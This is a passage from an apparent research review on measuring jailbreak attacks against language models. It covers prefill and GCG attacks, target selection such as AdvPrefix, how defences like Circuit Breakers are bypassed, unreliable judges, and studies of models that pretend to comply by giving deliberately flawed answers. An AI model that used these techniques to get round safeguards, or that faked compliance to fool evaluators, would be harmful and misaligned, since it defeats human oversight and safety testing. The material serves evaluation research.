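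The choice of prefilled text also matters. Qi and colleagues prefilled parts of actual harmful answers, but even among openings that only announce an answer, more specific ones seem more likely to make a model comply. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports that, across six recent open models, the average success rate was 19.6% for generic agreeable openings and 47.1% for openings that named the request, counting the best of five versions.

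### Answers that are useless on purpose

A model can also write an answer that looks right but is deliberately wrong, which is harder to recognise than a joke about steeping a verse. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested whether models prefer this to refusing. It gave more than 80 models a harmful request and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a flawed answer. The prompt included an example of each option and arguments for it.

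Many models pretended to comply. Newer and larger models in Google's Gemini family did so more often, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 almost never did. Across 41 models, the correlation between pretending and general capability was 0.21, which could easily be due to chance.

These rates don't measure how often models fake answers in ordinary use, because the researchers gave the models the idea and an example. The paper also cites less formal evidence that models do this without being given the idea. In reports on red-teaming, where developers attack their own models to find weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic describe "nuanced redirects", in which a model seems to go along with an attack but gives a safe answer.

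A faked answer can start with the target, so it can have a very low loss. It can also mislead people who label answers by hand. Someone who has never read a limerick might accept five unrhymed lines as one, and a labeller without specialist knowledge may not notice that a technical answer wouldn't work. Some of the roughly 10% of answers that Zhu and colleagues labelled as successes could be faked answers.

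A bad answer may not be deliberate, though. *Strategic Dishonesty* also points to evidence that some attacks make a model less capable, and optimised strings are often gibberish that could confuse it. If the limerick model writes five unrhymed lines after such a string, readers can't tell from the text alone whether it was avoiding the task or had lost track of it. The paper's three-way choice reduces this ambiguity because the model has to state its strategy before answering.

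### Have newer models learned to recover?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer models more often start with the target and then correct themselves because developers may have used the "Sure, here is" opening in training examples, teaching models either to avoid it or to change course after writing it. Geisler and colleagues also expect developers to concentrate on this opening because so many attacks use it. Both explanations are conjectures about what developers do. Qi and colleagues' experiment with answers that turn into refusals shows that such training can work, but it doesn't show that the developers of Llama-3 or Gemma-2 used it.

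The best evidence for the idea is that other openings, chosen separately for each model, worked much better on the same models. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is to be expected after training on a few constructed openings, because the training may not generalize to new ones.

But the researchers selected the new openings partly because models tended to comply after them, so these openings would have done better than "Sure, here is" even if nobody had trained the models against that phrase.

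The kinds of failure also fit the theory only partly. If Gemma-2 had learned from examples that break off into a refusal, we would expect many of its answers to do the same. But with shorter strings, 68% of its answers were unfaithful and only 17% were incomplete, the category that includes short refusals after the opening. Training could also teach a model to redirect a request instead of refusing it, as the red-team reports describe, but then Qi and colleagues' method is a poor guide to what developers did.

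Older models also behave this way. Llama-2, from 2023, gave unfaithful answers to about a quarter of the hand-labelled attacks. Xu and colleagues published their observations in 2026, but their main comparison uses Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral models from 2023. The newer models in Zhu and colleagues' study do this more often, and recovery training may have increased an existing tendency.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tests recovery more directly. It supplies the beginning of a harmful answer and checks whether the model refuses within the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, supplying 25 tokens reduced the refusal rate of ordinary models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as strongly protected against such continuations, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

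The same paper compares the ordinary Gemma-2-9B with a version trained to recover. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests, while the trained version refused 47% to 61% of the time. If Google did train Gemma-2 to recover, the training evidently didn't extend 500 tokens into an answer.

This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' results on the same model. Their prefilled text only introduces an answer, whereas these tests supply part of one. *Any-Depth Alignment* also detects refusals by keywords, so it would miss the jokes and diversions that made up most of Gemma-2's failures in the GCG attacks. Gemma-2 may be good at avoiding a task when it has only introduced an answer, but poor at stopping once it has started giving one.

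*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that recovery training is widespread. It argues that most current safety methods still focus on the first few tokens. In its test on 100 AdvBench requests, attacks succeeded more often as the supplied harmful text got longer. Models could have had some training on short openings such as "Sure, here is", but the result is inconsistent with a general ability to recover.

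A better test of the theory would compare versions of one model saved at different stages of training. *Strategic Dishonesty* did this for faked answers, using the open models Tülu-3 and MiroThinker. Versions trained only on example answers faked slightly more often than versions also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering made no significant difference either, and models that lied more in a separate honesty test weren't more likely to fake. To test recovery the same way, one could prefill "Sure, here is" in each version and label the continuations by hand. If safety training causes the failures, they should be much rarer in the version saved before that training.

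## Can a model comply when the loss is high?

A model can comply without producing the target text, so a high loss doesn't show that it refuses. For example, Liao and Sun plotted adversarial strings, and many of those with a higher loss worked.

Suppose that only answers that comply ever start with the target. Then

P(target | x) = w · q

where w is the share of answers that comply and q is the share of those that start with the target. Taking negative logarithms gives

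L(x) = −log w − log q

The first term is high when the model rarely complies, and the second is high when its compliant answers rarely start with the target. The loss is their sum, so a tester needs another way to separate them.

One way to test whether a model can comply when the loss is high is to measure the loss on a request it always accepts. The table compares two invented models that sometimes decline limericks but always write haiku.

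| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the limerick request (w) | 10% | 80% |
| Starts compliant answers with "Sure, here is" (q) | 60% | 1% |
| Loss on the limerick request | 2.81 | 4.83 |
| Loss on a haiku request | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| Difference | 2.30 | 0.22 |

Model B has the higher loss on the limerick request, yet it complies eight times as often. On the haiku request w is 1, so the loss there comes only from the wording. Subtracting each model's haiku loss from its limerick loss leaves 0.22 for model B and 2.30 for the other model, which convert to compliance rates of 80% and 10%. The correction is exact only if a model starts its limericks and haiku in the same way, but even a rough baseline would stop a tester from ranking model B as more robust.

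### A baseline from a harmless request

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran a small test of this kind with a harmless request for a blog post about training a language model with the "transformers" software library. The target was "Sure, here's a blog post", followed by the rest of the request. For each model, they computed the average loss over the whole target and the loss on "Sure" alone.

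Losses varied widely between models, so the target does not suit them all equally well. They were extremely high for many versions with extra safety training, including one trained with Circuit Breakers and others trained on simulated attacks. Beyer and colleagues think this is probably because the training data contained agreeable openings of the same form as the target. These models may have learned to avoid the phrase itself, even when there is nothing to refuse.

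Another possible explanation is that the extra training made the models refuse harmless requests. Thompson and Sklar's *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that the method raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts, from 4% to 38.5%. A model that refuses to write the blog post would also have a high loss on "Sure". This explanation seems less likely, because many OR-Bench prompts resemble harmful requests and a request for a blog post about a software library doesn't. A tester should still read the answers to the baseline request before attributing its loss to wording.

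The test used only one request, so it can't provide an exact correction for each model. But it shows that a loss of, say, 3 on a harmful request means little without the same model's loss on a harmless one for comparison. Averaging the loss over tokens doesn't solve this, and it adds a complication because models can split the same target into different numbers of tokens.

### How models usually begin

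Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, measured the loss of the usual "Sure, here is" target on harmful requests before any search had changed the prompts. The loss averaged 0.79 for Guanaco-7B, 0.89 for Vicuna-7B, 2.19 for Mistral-7B, 2.22 for Llama-2-7B and 3.13 for Llama-3-8B. These are almost certainly averages per token. If 3.13 were a sum over the whole target, Llama-3 would typically give the exact target a probability of about 4% after a plain harmful request, which is implausible for a model that nearly always refuses such requests.

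Because the requests were harmful, these figures reflect both refusal and the wording of the target. To reduce the effect of wording, Sun and colleagues changed the target to match how the two Llama models usually answered harmless requests. With the same prompts, the average loss fell from 3.13 to 1.26 on Llama-3 and from 2.22 to 1.37 on Llama-2.

Part of this fall probably comes from averaging the loss over tokens. The new targets start with a stock sentence about being happy to help, which adds about seven tokens, most of them easy to predict once the sentence has begun. If the original target had 15 tokens, the summed loss would have fallen from 47 to 28 on Llama-3 but only from 33 to about 30 on Llama-2. The new target is clearly more natural for Llama-3, but on Llama-2 the added length may account for much of the drop in average loss.

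Sun and colleagues also noticed that Llama-2 consistently puts a space before its answer. The space is a separate token, and leaving it out of the target can raise the loss considerably. Suppose the limerick model always writes a space and then "Sure". If a tester's target starts directly with "Sure", the model gives that token a very low probability, because the space always comes first in its answers. The tester can't see the problem by reading the answers, since software often strips the space when it converts tokens to text.

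Beyer and colleagues measured the effect by running GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 HarmBench requests. They tested the prompt from every step of the search and counted a request as a success if any of its prompts worked. After 250 steps, GCG had succeeded on 91% of requests when the target included the space and on 63% when it didn't. With the space, the loss also quickly fell to less than half its value in the other run. A tester who overlooked the space would have concluded that the model was more robust than it is.

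Zhu and colleagues tested the wording more directly on Llama-3. They replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the targets and ran GCG again, and the final losses were consistently lower. The effect on success is less clear, since they report higher success rates in the main text but write in a caption that the rates "remain the same or improve slightly". Any gain was probably small. An easier target can reduce direct refusals, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the incomplete and unfaithful answers that were also common on Llama-3.

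The two papers also disagree about how Llama-3 normally begins its responses. Zhu and colleagues say it typically starts with "Here", while Sun and colleagues say it often starts with the sentence about being happy to help. Both could be right, because the opening may depend on the request and the system prompt. A useful baseline should therefore keep the same system prompt and request a similar kind of text, such as a haiku if the harmful request asks for a limerick.

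### A loss that rose while the attack was working

In Geisler and colleagues' run on Llama 3 8B, the loss on the fixed affirmative text rose again once the model's greedy answer was harmful. The fixed text never had to become very likely, because a small increase in its probability was enough for the model to give harmful answers with other wordings.

The rise comes partly from how the search weights answers by their judge scores. Each answer's weight is its own score, minus the sum of the other scores divided by the number of answers, minus a small constant. The search makes answers with a negative weight less likely.

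Suppose the fixed text has its minimum score of 0.5. While the model's two other answers score 0, the fixed text has a weight of about 0.47, so the search favors prompts that make it more likely. Once there are three other answers that each score 1, the fixed text scores lower than they do, its weight drops to about −0.28, and the search favors prompts that make it less likely.

The run doesn't show what a search on target loss alone would have found. It is also a single example, picked at random, and the harmfulness scores come from the same judge that guided the search.

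Geisler and colleagues noticed another way for a model to comply despite a high loss. In some of their successful attacks, the model refused in its first sentences and then answered anyway. The limerick model might write "I'm sorry, I don't write limericks" and then write a limerick about a teapot. The target loss would be high, and matching against a list of refusal phrases would also classify the response as a refusal, even though the model had complied.

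### Defences that suppress one opening

If a defence makes a model less likely to say "Sure, here is" without making it less likely to comply, attacks that use this phrase as their target can fail more often. Suppose a developer trains the limerick model to avoid starting with "Sure", but it still answers each prompt with a limerick as often as before. The table gives the target loss for three prompts, again assuming that only answers with a limerick start with the target.

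| Prompt | Answers with a limerick | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 2.81 | 9.21 |
| Request for a wedding toast in verse | 80% | 0.73 | 7.13 |
| Plain request that also asks for the target's wording | 10% | 2.41 | 3.00 |

Before the training, a search on target loss would choose the wedding toast, which works 80% of the time. Afterwards, it would choose the third prompt, which works 10% of the time. The measured success rate would drop from 80% to 10%, even though the wedding toast still works just as often.

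A high loss doesn't have to mislead the search this way. If the training had made the target equally rare in compliant answers to all three prompts, the wording would add the same amount to every loss, and the wedding toast would still rank first. But in the example, the third prompt raises the target's share of compliant answers from 0.1% to 50%, which lowers the loss by 6.2. Raising compliance from 10% to 100% would lower it by only 2.3. Once a defence has made the target's wording very unlikely, a search can lower the loss more by making that wording likely again than by getting the model to comply.

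Beyer and colleagues give R2D2, a model trained against GCG attacks in the HarmBench paper, as a real example. Its protection carries over fairly well to other attacks that use the dataset's targets, such as AutoDAN, but the model remains vulnerable to PAIR, which doesn't rely heavily on a target. AutoDAN and PAIR both produce readable prompts, so the difference can't just be due to R2D2 resisting gibberish. But the two attacks also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the target is the cause.

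The problem is worse when developers train and test a defence on the same requests and targets. The defence may have learned the openings used in the test, in which case its score will overstate how well it handles others. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixed, separate sets of prompts for training and evaluation. But the two sets would need different openings as well as different requests to show whether a defence is suppressing a single phrase. A tester can also include an attack that doesn't use a target.

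Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a defence fails against a new opening. Circuit Breakers is a defence that trains a model to erase the internal representations associated with harmful output. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that a model defended this way had a "moderate vulnerability" to other target openings. Thompson and Sklar had tried several openings on one request and found one that worked on the fourth attempt. In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that they had chosen and tested the opening on the same request, and argued that a developer could easily train a model against any plausible opening that doesn't refuse.

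The reply was that there are very many such openings, and that no known model had come close to resisting all of them. The critic accepted that it was unclear how well such training would generalise, but still saw it as a natural next step for a developer. They also disagreed about what a defence should achieve. One working opening reveals a weakness if the defence has to hold in the worst case, but if its purpose is to make attacks harder, a tester has to measure how much extra work the new opening takes, which a single success can't show.

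Nobody in the exchange had measured how well training on many openings works. The results for R2D2 and the higher success that Zhu and colleagues achieved with openings chosen for each model both suggest that training against one kind of target can leave a model open to other attacks. But neither tests the critic's proposal. That would require training a model against a wide range of openings, attacking it with openings it hadn't seen, and checking whether the complete answers comply.

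## How reliable are the judges on the other side of the comparison?

Judges make many mistakes, most often on answers that start by agreeing to the request but then don't comply. Target loss fails on the same answers, so checking it against such a judge can make it look more accurate than it is. Published audits disagree widely about how often judges are wrong, partly because they test judges on different kinds of answers.

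### What counts as success?

The table lists the usual criteria and whether each would count an answer consisting only of "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot."

| Criterion | How it works | Does the bare opening count? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Succeeds if no phrase from a list of refusals appears | Yes |
| Target check | Succeeds if the answer starts with the target | Yes |
| HarmBench classifier | A Llama-2-13B model trained for the task answers yes or no | Yes, in one published example |
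| StrongREJECT | Scores the answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the researcher picks a cut-off | No, in the same example |
| Human labels | A person follows written guidelines | Depends on the guidelines |

In the published example, from Zhu and colleagues, the model announced an answer to a harmful request and then stopped. StrongREJECT detected that the content was missing and scored the response 0.13. However, it failed to detect the joke in a sarcastic answer, similar to the limerick model's joke about steeping a verse, and scored that answer 0.93.

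Human labellers also apply different rules. Zhu and colleagues required a complete and realistic answer, while the labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Five unrhymed lines presented as a limerick would fail under the first rule and could pass under the second. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful answers as successes, so half a limerick might pass there. The cut-off for StrongREJECT was 0.6 in Zhu and colleagues' study and 0.5 in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so an answer scoring 0.55 would fail in the first and pass in the second.

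A judge can also refuse to evaluate a response, because many judges are chat models with their own safety training. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by prefilling their judge's reply with an affirmative phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a model without safety training.

### Keywords against GPT-4o

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three models and scored the answers in two ways. They call the first check "prefix-based", but it only looks for refusal phrases, so an answer can pass without containing the target. For the second, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

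| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | Not reported | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | Not reported | 12.3% |

If every answer that GPT-4o called harmful also passed the keyword check, about a third of Qwen's passing answers on AdvBench and about two-fifths of Llama's were harmless. The keyword check was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, because its reasoning text rarely contains phrases like "I'm sorry".

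The choice of criterion can also decide whether a new method looks better than an old one. Tan and colleagues tested a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate at random. On Llama-3.2-1B, the variant raised the keyword success rate from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the success rate judged by GPT-4o hardly changed. The keyword gain may be noise, since it is smaller than ordinary GCG's standard deviation of 5.1 points.

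GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the table shows how far the two criteria disagree, not how often either is wrong. String matching can also give the lower success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that rewords requests persuasively. Its success rate was zero on every model by AdvBench's string-matching check, but as high as 43% by a judge model, even for GPT models. In another case, two methods disagreed about which model was more robust. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a rule-based check, but 64% and 36% by a ChatGPT judge.

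### Errors on incomplete and unfaithful answers

Zhu and colleagues tested three judges on their 800 hand-labelled answers: the HarmBench classifier, a Llama-3-70B judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench, and a small StrongREJECT model built on Gemma-2B. None of them classified a direct refusal as a success. All the false positives (harmless answers classified as harmful) were incomplete or unfaithful answers. About 10% of attacks on Gemma-2 had worked, but judges classified nearly 40% as successful. If that 40% included all the real successes, about three in four were false positives.

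StrongREJECT came closest to the human labels, but the comparison slightly favours it because Zhu and colleagues chose its cut-off to fit the same 800 answers. They suggest that judges do worse on newer models because developers designed the judges around older models, whose answers were mostly either refusals or harmful.

A judge can distort the comparison between two models even if it treats their answers identically. Suppose it counts 35% of incomplete and unfaithful answers as successes and makes no other mistakes. In the runs with shorter strings, about 85% of Gemma-2's answers were incomplete or unfaithful, so the judge would add 30 points to its success rate. On Llama-2, where the share was 24% according to the hand labels, it would add only 8.

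The same judge would also make target loss look like a better predictor of success than it is. The table compares invented results for prompts with low and high losses. In these results, every refusal contains a listed phrase and no other answer does.

| | Low loss | High loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that comply | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Incomplete or unfaithful answers | 50% | 5% | |
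| Direct refusals | 30% | 85% | |
| Success according to the judge | 37.5% | 11.8% | 26 points |
| Success according to refusal keywords | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

The model complies with low-loss prompts only 10 percentage points more often than with higher-loss prompts, but the judge's scores would show a gap of 26 points and the keyword list's a gap of 55. Both measures score responses higher when the model doesn't refuse, and a lower loss mostly just reduces refusals.

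### The near-chance result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), the harshest of these audits, tested five attacks on four models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B) using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were GCG, Geisler and colleagues' judge-guided version of GCG, PAIR, plain requests with repeated sampling, and Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request's spelling and can sample 10,000 answers.

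People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a quiz rated the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and they agreed on 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper prints 78% beside that count, but this contradicts its own distribution of ratings. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were therefore wrong on this sample. That isn't its error rate in ordinary use, because attacks that sample thousands of answers give a judge thousands of chances to make a mistake.

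The researchers then tested four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was often close to that. They examined three ways in which the answers in a robustness test can differ from those used to validate a judge:

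- Attack shift: some attacks produce garbled or unusual text. Average accuracy differed considerably between attacks, but no attack was hardest to judge for every model.
- Model shift: models write in different styles. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.
- Data shift: some subjects are harder to judge than others. The researchers give subtle propaganda as an example of a harder one and explicit violence as an easier one.

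Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The researchers released these requests as a benchmark called ReliableBench. The 70% is probably optimistic, since they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy.

Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either. One reason is that combining weak judges helps little. If three judges are each right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 57% of the time. The other reason is that the judges' errors aren't independent. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong.

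The researchers also checked whether agreement between judges is a sign that they are right. If p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful, their agreement score is

S = 1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict gets an agreement score of 1, a three-to-one split gets 0.19, and a tie gets 0. For several requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges were consistently wrong, so a tester can't replace human labels by keeping only unanimous verdicts.

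In another result directly relevant to target loss, people rated flagged answers from later in the attacks as no more harmful than earlier ones. The researchers conclude that optimisation mainly breaks down refusals and doesn't make the content more harmful. The evidence is indirect, though, because StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals from both early and late steps.

### Correcting a reported success rate

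*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

False positives build up when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the chance of at least one false positive is 63% after 1,000 harmless answers and almost 100% after 10,000. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report attacks with many attempts separately from attacks that test a single prompt.

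*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several positive verdicts per request before counting the request as a success. At a precision of 22%, one flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, while ten have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The 92% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If a judge tends to mislabel every answer to a particular request, ten positive verdicts may be little better evidence than one.

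The correction deals only with false positives. A judge can also miss harmful answers, and when this has made the success rate too low, multiplying by precision lowers it further.

### Why do other audits find better judges?

A judge can be near chance on difficult answers and still be highly accurate overall. Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals, all of which the judge classifies correctly, and 100 harder answers, of which it gets 55 right. The judge's overall accuracy is 95.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures accuracy on answers close to the second group. Its answers may be even harder, because StrongREJECT had already misjudged all the harmless ones as harmful, and judges share errors.

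*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers from HarmBench's validation set. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97, meaning it found 97% of the harmful answers. Three general chat models had similar or higher precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If half the answers in a test were harmful, the classifier would give a success rate of 58%, while the chat model with the lowest recall would give about 3%.

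For newer models, missed successes may be a bigger problem than false positives. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three evaluators with human labels on 600 examples, most of them from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evaluators agreed with the human labels on 89% of the examples but missed 23.6% of the real successes (33% for biology requests and 11.4% for cyber requests). False positives stayed below 8% in every subject. The agreement figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers re-examined the examples where people and evaluators disagreed but not those where they agreed.

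Audits have even found opposite errors in the same family of judges. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found that Llama Guard called many harmless answers unsafe, while a GPT judge had far fewer false positives but agreed less with people overall. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that the original Llama Guard had few false positives but missed harmful answers at an exceptionally high rate. The two papers may have used different versions of Llama Guard, but a tester still can't assume that an old audit applies to a new set of answers.

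Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on nearly 5.3 million answers. The difference between the attack success rates under the two judges varied by up to 25% depending on the attack and by up to 24% depending on the model, although all four models in the second comparison derive from Mistral-7B. Switching judges can therefore shift one model's result far more than another's, but without human labels the comparison can't show which judge was wrong.

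They recommend using at least two judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. Checking that many is enough to detect a precision of 22%, but not to detect small differences. If half of 100 flagged answers turn out to be harmful, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way.

### The judge's own prompt

Researchers who use a general model as a judge also have to write its instructions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a framework called RobustJudge to test how much those instructions matter. The judges in the study rated the quality of work such as translations and code, so the results aren't error rates for harmfulness judges.

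In one test, a judge had to choose between a good translation and a bad one with text added to trick the judge. The table shows how often three models failed to choose the good translation under three widely used sets of instructions when the trick was the same.

| Judge model | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0% | 73.3% |
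| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

The Arena-Hard instructions are the best of the three sets for Llama and the worst for the other two models. Li and colleagues also optimised their own set, which cut Mistral's failure rate from 96.3% to 14.2%. They say their set consistently beats the existing ones, but OpenChat-3.5, the model they optimised it for, failed on 6.1% of comparisons across three tricks when using it, against 2.1% with Arena-Hard.

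Choosing a stronger model doesn't reliably help. In a separate test where judges gave scores, the tricks worked on average 83% of the time on GPT-5 and 62% on JudgeLM-13B, an older model trained for judging, though they usually moved GPT-5's scores only a little. A judge's behavior is hard to predict from the model's name alone, so reports of a success rate should also give the judge's exact instructions and cut-off.

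### Answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong

*Strategic Dishonesty* tested whether judges can recognise a faked answer. The researchers instructed more than 80 models to write answers that look harmful but contain deliberate flaws, removed the refusals and gave the rest to eight judges. The fakes fooled all eight, including StrongREJECT and another judge designed to separate accuracy from compliance. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attributed to its tendency to miss harmful answers in general.

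These results depend on the fakes being harmless. A model might try to write a flawed answer but include accurate information by mistake. A judge that labels such an answer harmful would then be correct.

The researchers then looked for signs of dishonesty inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on examples of the same fact presented honestly and dishonestly. They validated the probe with maths problems that were reworded to sound harmful but whose answers anyone can check. If a model solves the harmless version but gets the reworded one wrong after an instruction to deceive, the error is probably deliberate.

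The probe worked well on some larger models and poorly on small ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96% on QwQ-32B and 73% on Qwen3-32B, but only 8% on Qwen3-4B. On three models with 32 billion parameters, it flagged over 99% of the faked answers and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so outside testers can't use one on a closed commercial model.

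In one experiment, the loss and a judge failed together. The researchers ran GCG on Qwen3-32B with 50 harmful requests and a system prompt that told the model to fake its answers. The search quickly produced the target, and the HarmBench classifier called the answers harmful, but the probe flagged 96% of them as dishonest. With an ordinary safety prompt, the probe classified the compliant answers as honest. Because the model was told to deceive, the 96% doesn't estimate how common fake answers are in normal tests.

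### Reading the two scores together

The table combines the two scores for the limerick request. "Low" means a summed loss below 0.69, which guarantees that greedy decoding will write the target. Each cell gives the straightforward explanation, then one in which the judge is wrong.

| | Judge finds a limerick ("harmful") | Judge finds no limerick ("harmless") |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | The model wrote the target and a limerick, or it wrote a fake one that the judge accepted | The model wrote the target and then refused or changed the subject, or the judge missed a real limerick |
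| High loss | The model wrote a limerick after a different opening, or the judge accepted something else | The model refused, or it wrote a limerick after a different opening and the judge missed it |

Even when a low loss coincides with a harmful verdict, which looks like the safest result, the answer may be unfinished, sarcastic or faked. Reading the whole answer is enough to catch an unfinished or sarcastic one, but catching a fake requires checking the content, for instance whether the lines rhyme. A second judge is weak confirmation because it may make the same mistake.

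If the loss is low but the judge labels the answer harmless, the tester should first check that the answer contains the target. If it doesn't, the reported loss may be an average over tokens, which can be low even when the first word is improbable. If the target is there, reading the rest of the answer shows whether the model failed to comply or the judge made a mistake. For example, a judge might reject a finished limerick because of a warning at the end, which the tester could check by removing the warning and running the judge again.

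When the loss is high but the judge reports a success, the model may tend to open its answers with words other than the target, which a baseline such as the haiku request can reveal. The success may also be a false positive, especially if the tester sampled many answers and kept the only one the judge flagged. The tester should read that answer and sample more from the same prompt to see whether the model complies again.

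A high loss with a harmless verdict usually means the model refused, and both scores handle refusals well. But both can be wrong when the model apologises first and then writes the requested limerick. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer changed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts from chat models used as judges. Running the judge again with the answer's first sentence removed would catch many of these cases.

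Testers also need to read a random sample of the answers that the judge rejected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left these answers out because there were too many. If 1% of the rejected answers are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Testers would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

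## What happens when the objective is changed?

Changing the objective while keeping the search procedure the same tests whether target loss limits the search. If more attacks succeed, the loss was limiting it. If the success rate stays the same, the limit is probably elsewhere, such as in the search procedure. Suppose a search for limericks returns the scripted prompt when it minimises target loss and the birthday prompt when it uses another objective. The search was able to find the birthday prompt in both cases, but target loss ranked it too low.

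Few published comparisons change only the objective. A new objective may need more computation or use a judge's verdicts, and researchers sometimes also change which parts of the prompt the search can edit. They have tried choosing a better target, contrasting the target with a refusal, and having a judge score the model's own answers.

### Choosing a better target

Zhu and colleagues kept the loss and changed only the text it scores. Their method, AdvPrefix, collects candidate openings from models that no longer refuse, and steers the wording towards what the tested model would naturally write. It then favours openings that the tested model is already fairly likely to produce and that tend to lead to a compliant answer when prefilled. It chooses a separate target for each request and model. For a limerick model that usually starts with "Here's", the target might become "Here's a five-line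 limerick about a teapot".

The abstract reports that this raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. Elsewhere the paper reports rises from 16% to 70% and from 70% to 80%. These figures come from different experiments, which the table shows side by side. In the first two results columns, the search adds a string to the request, and in the last two it writes the whole prompt.

| Model | Added string, usual target | Added string, selected target | Whole prompt, usual target | Whole prompt, selected target |
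|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 26% | 39% | 42% | 73% |
| Llama-3 | 16% | 70% | 14% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1 | 17% | 54% | 47% | 59% |
| Gemma-2 | 10% | 51% | 7% | 51% |

Changing the target alone caused the rises from 14% to 80% and from 16% to 70%. The rise from 70% to 80% came from letting the search control the whole prompt while keeping the selected targets.

On Llama-3 and Gemma-2, controlling the whole prompt did not help with the usual target, so the target was clearly what limited success. But on Llama-3.1, controlling the whole prompt raised success from 17% to 47% with the usual target, and using the selected targets as well added only 12 points. On Llama-2, each change helped by itself, and the gain from both together was larger than the sum of their separate gains.

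Zhu and colleagues also sorted the failures by type, which helps separate two possible effects of a better target. It could make direct refusals rarer, or make the model more likely to comply once it hasn't refused. The table gives both for the runs with shorter added strings, first with the usual target and then with the selected one. The last column is a rough estimate of c, the share of answers that comply among those starting with the target.

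| Model | Answers that weren't direct refusals | Complied, among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 28% → 30% | 47% → 80% |
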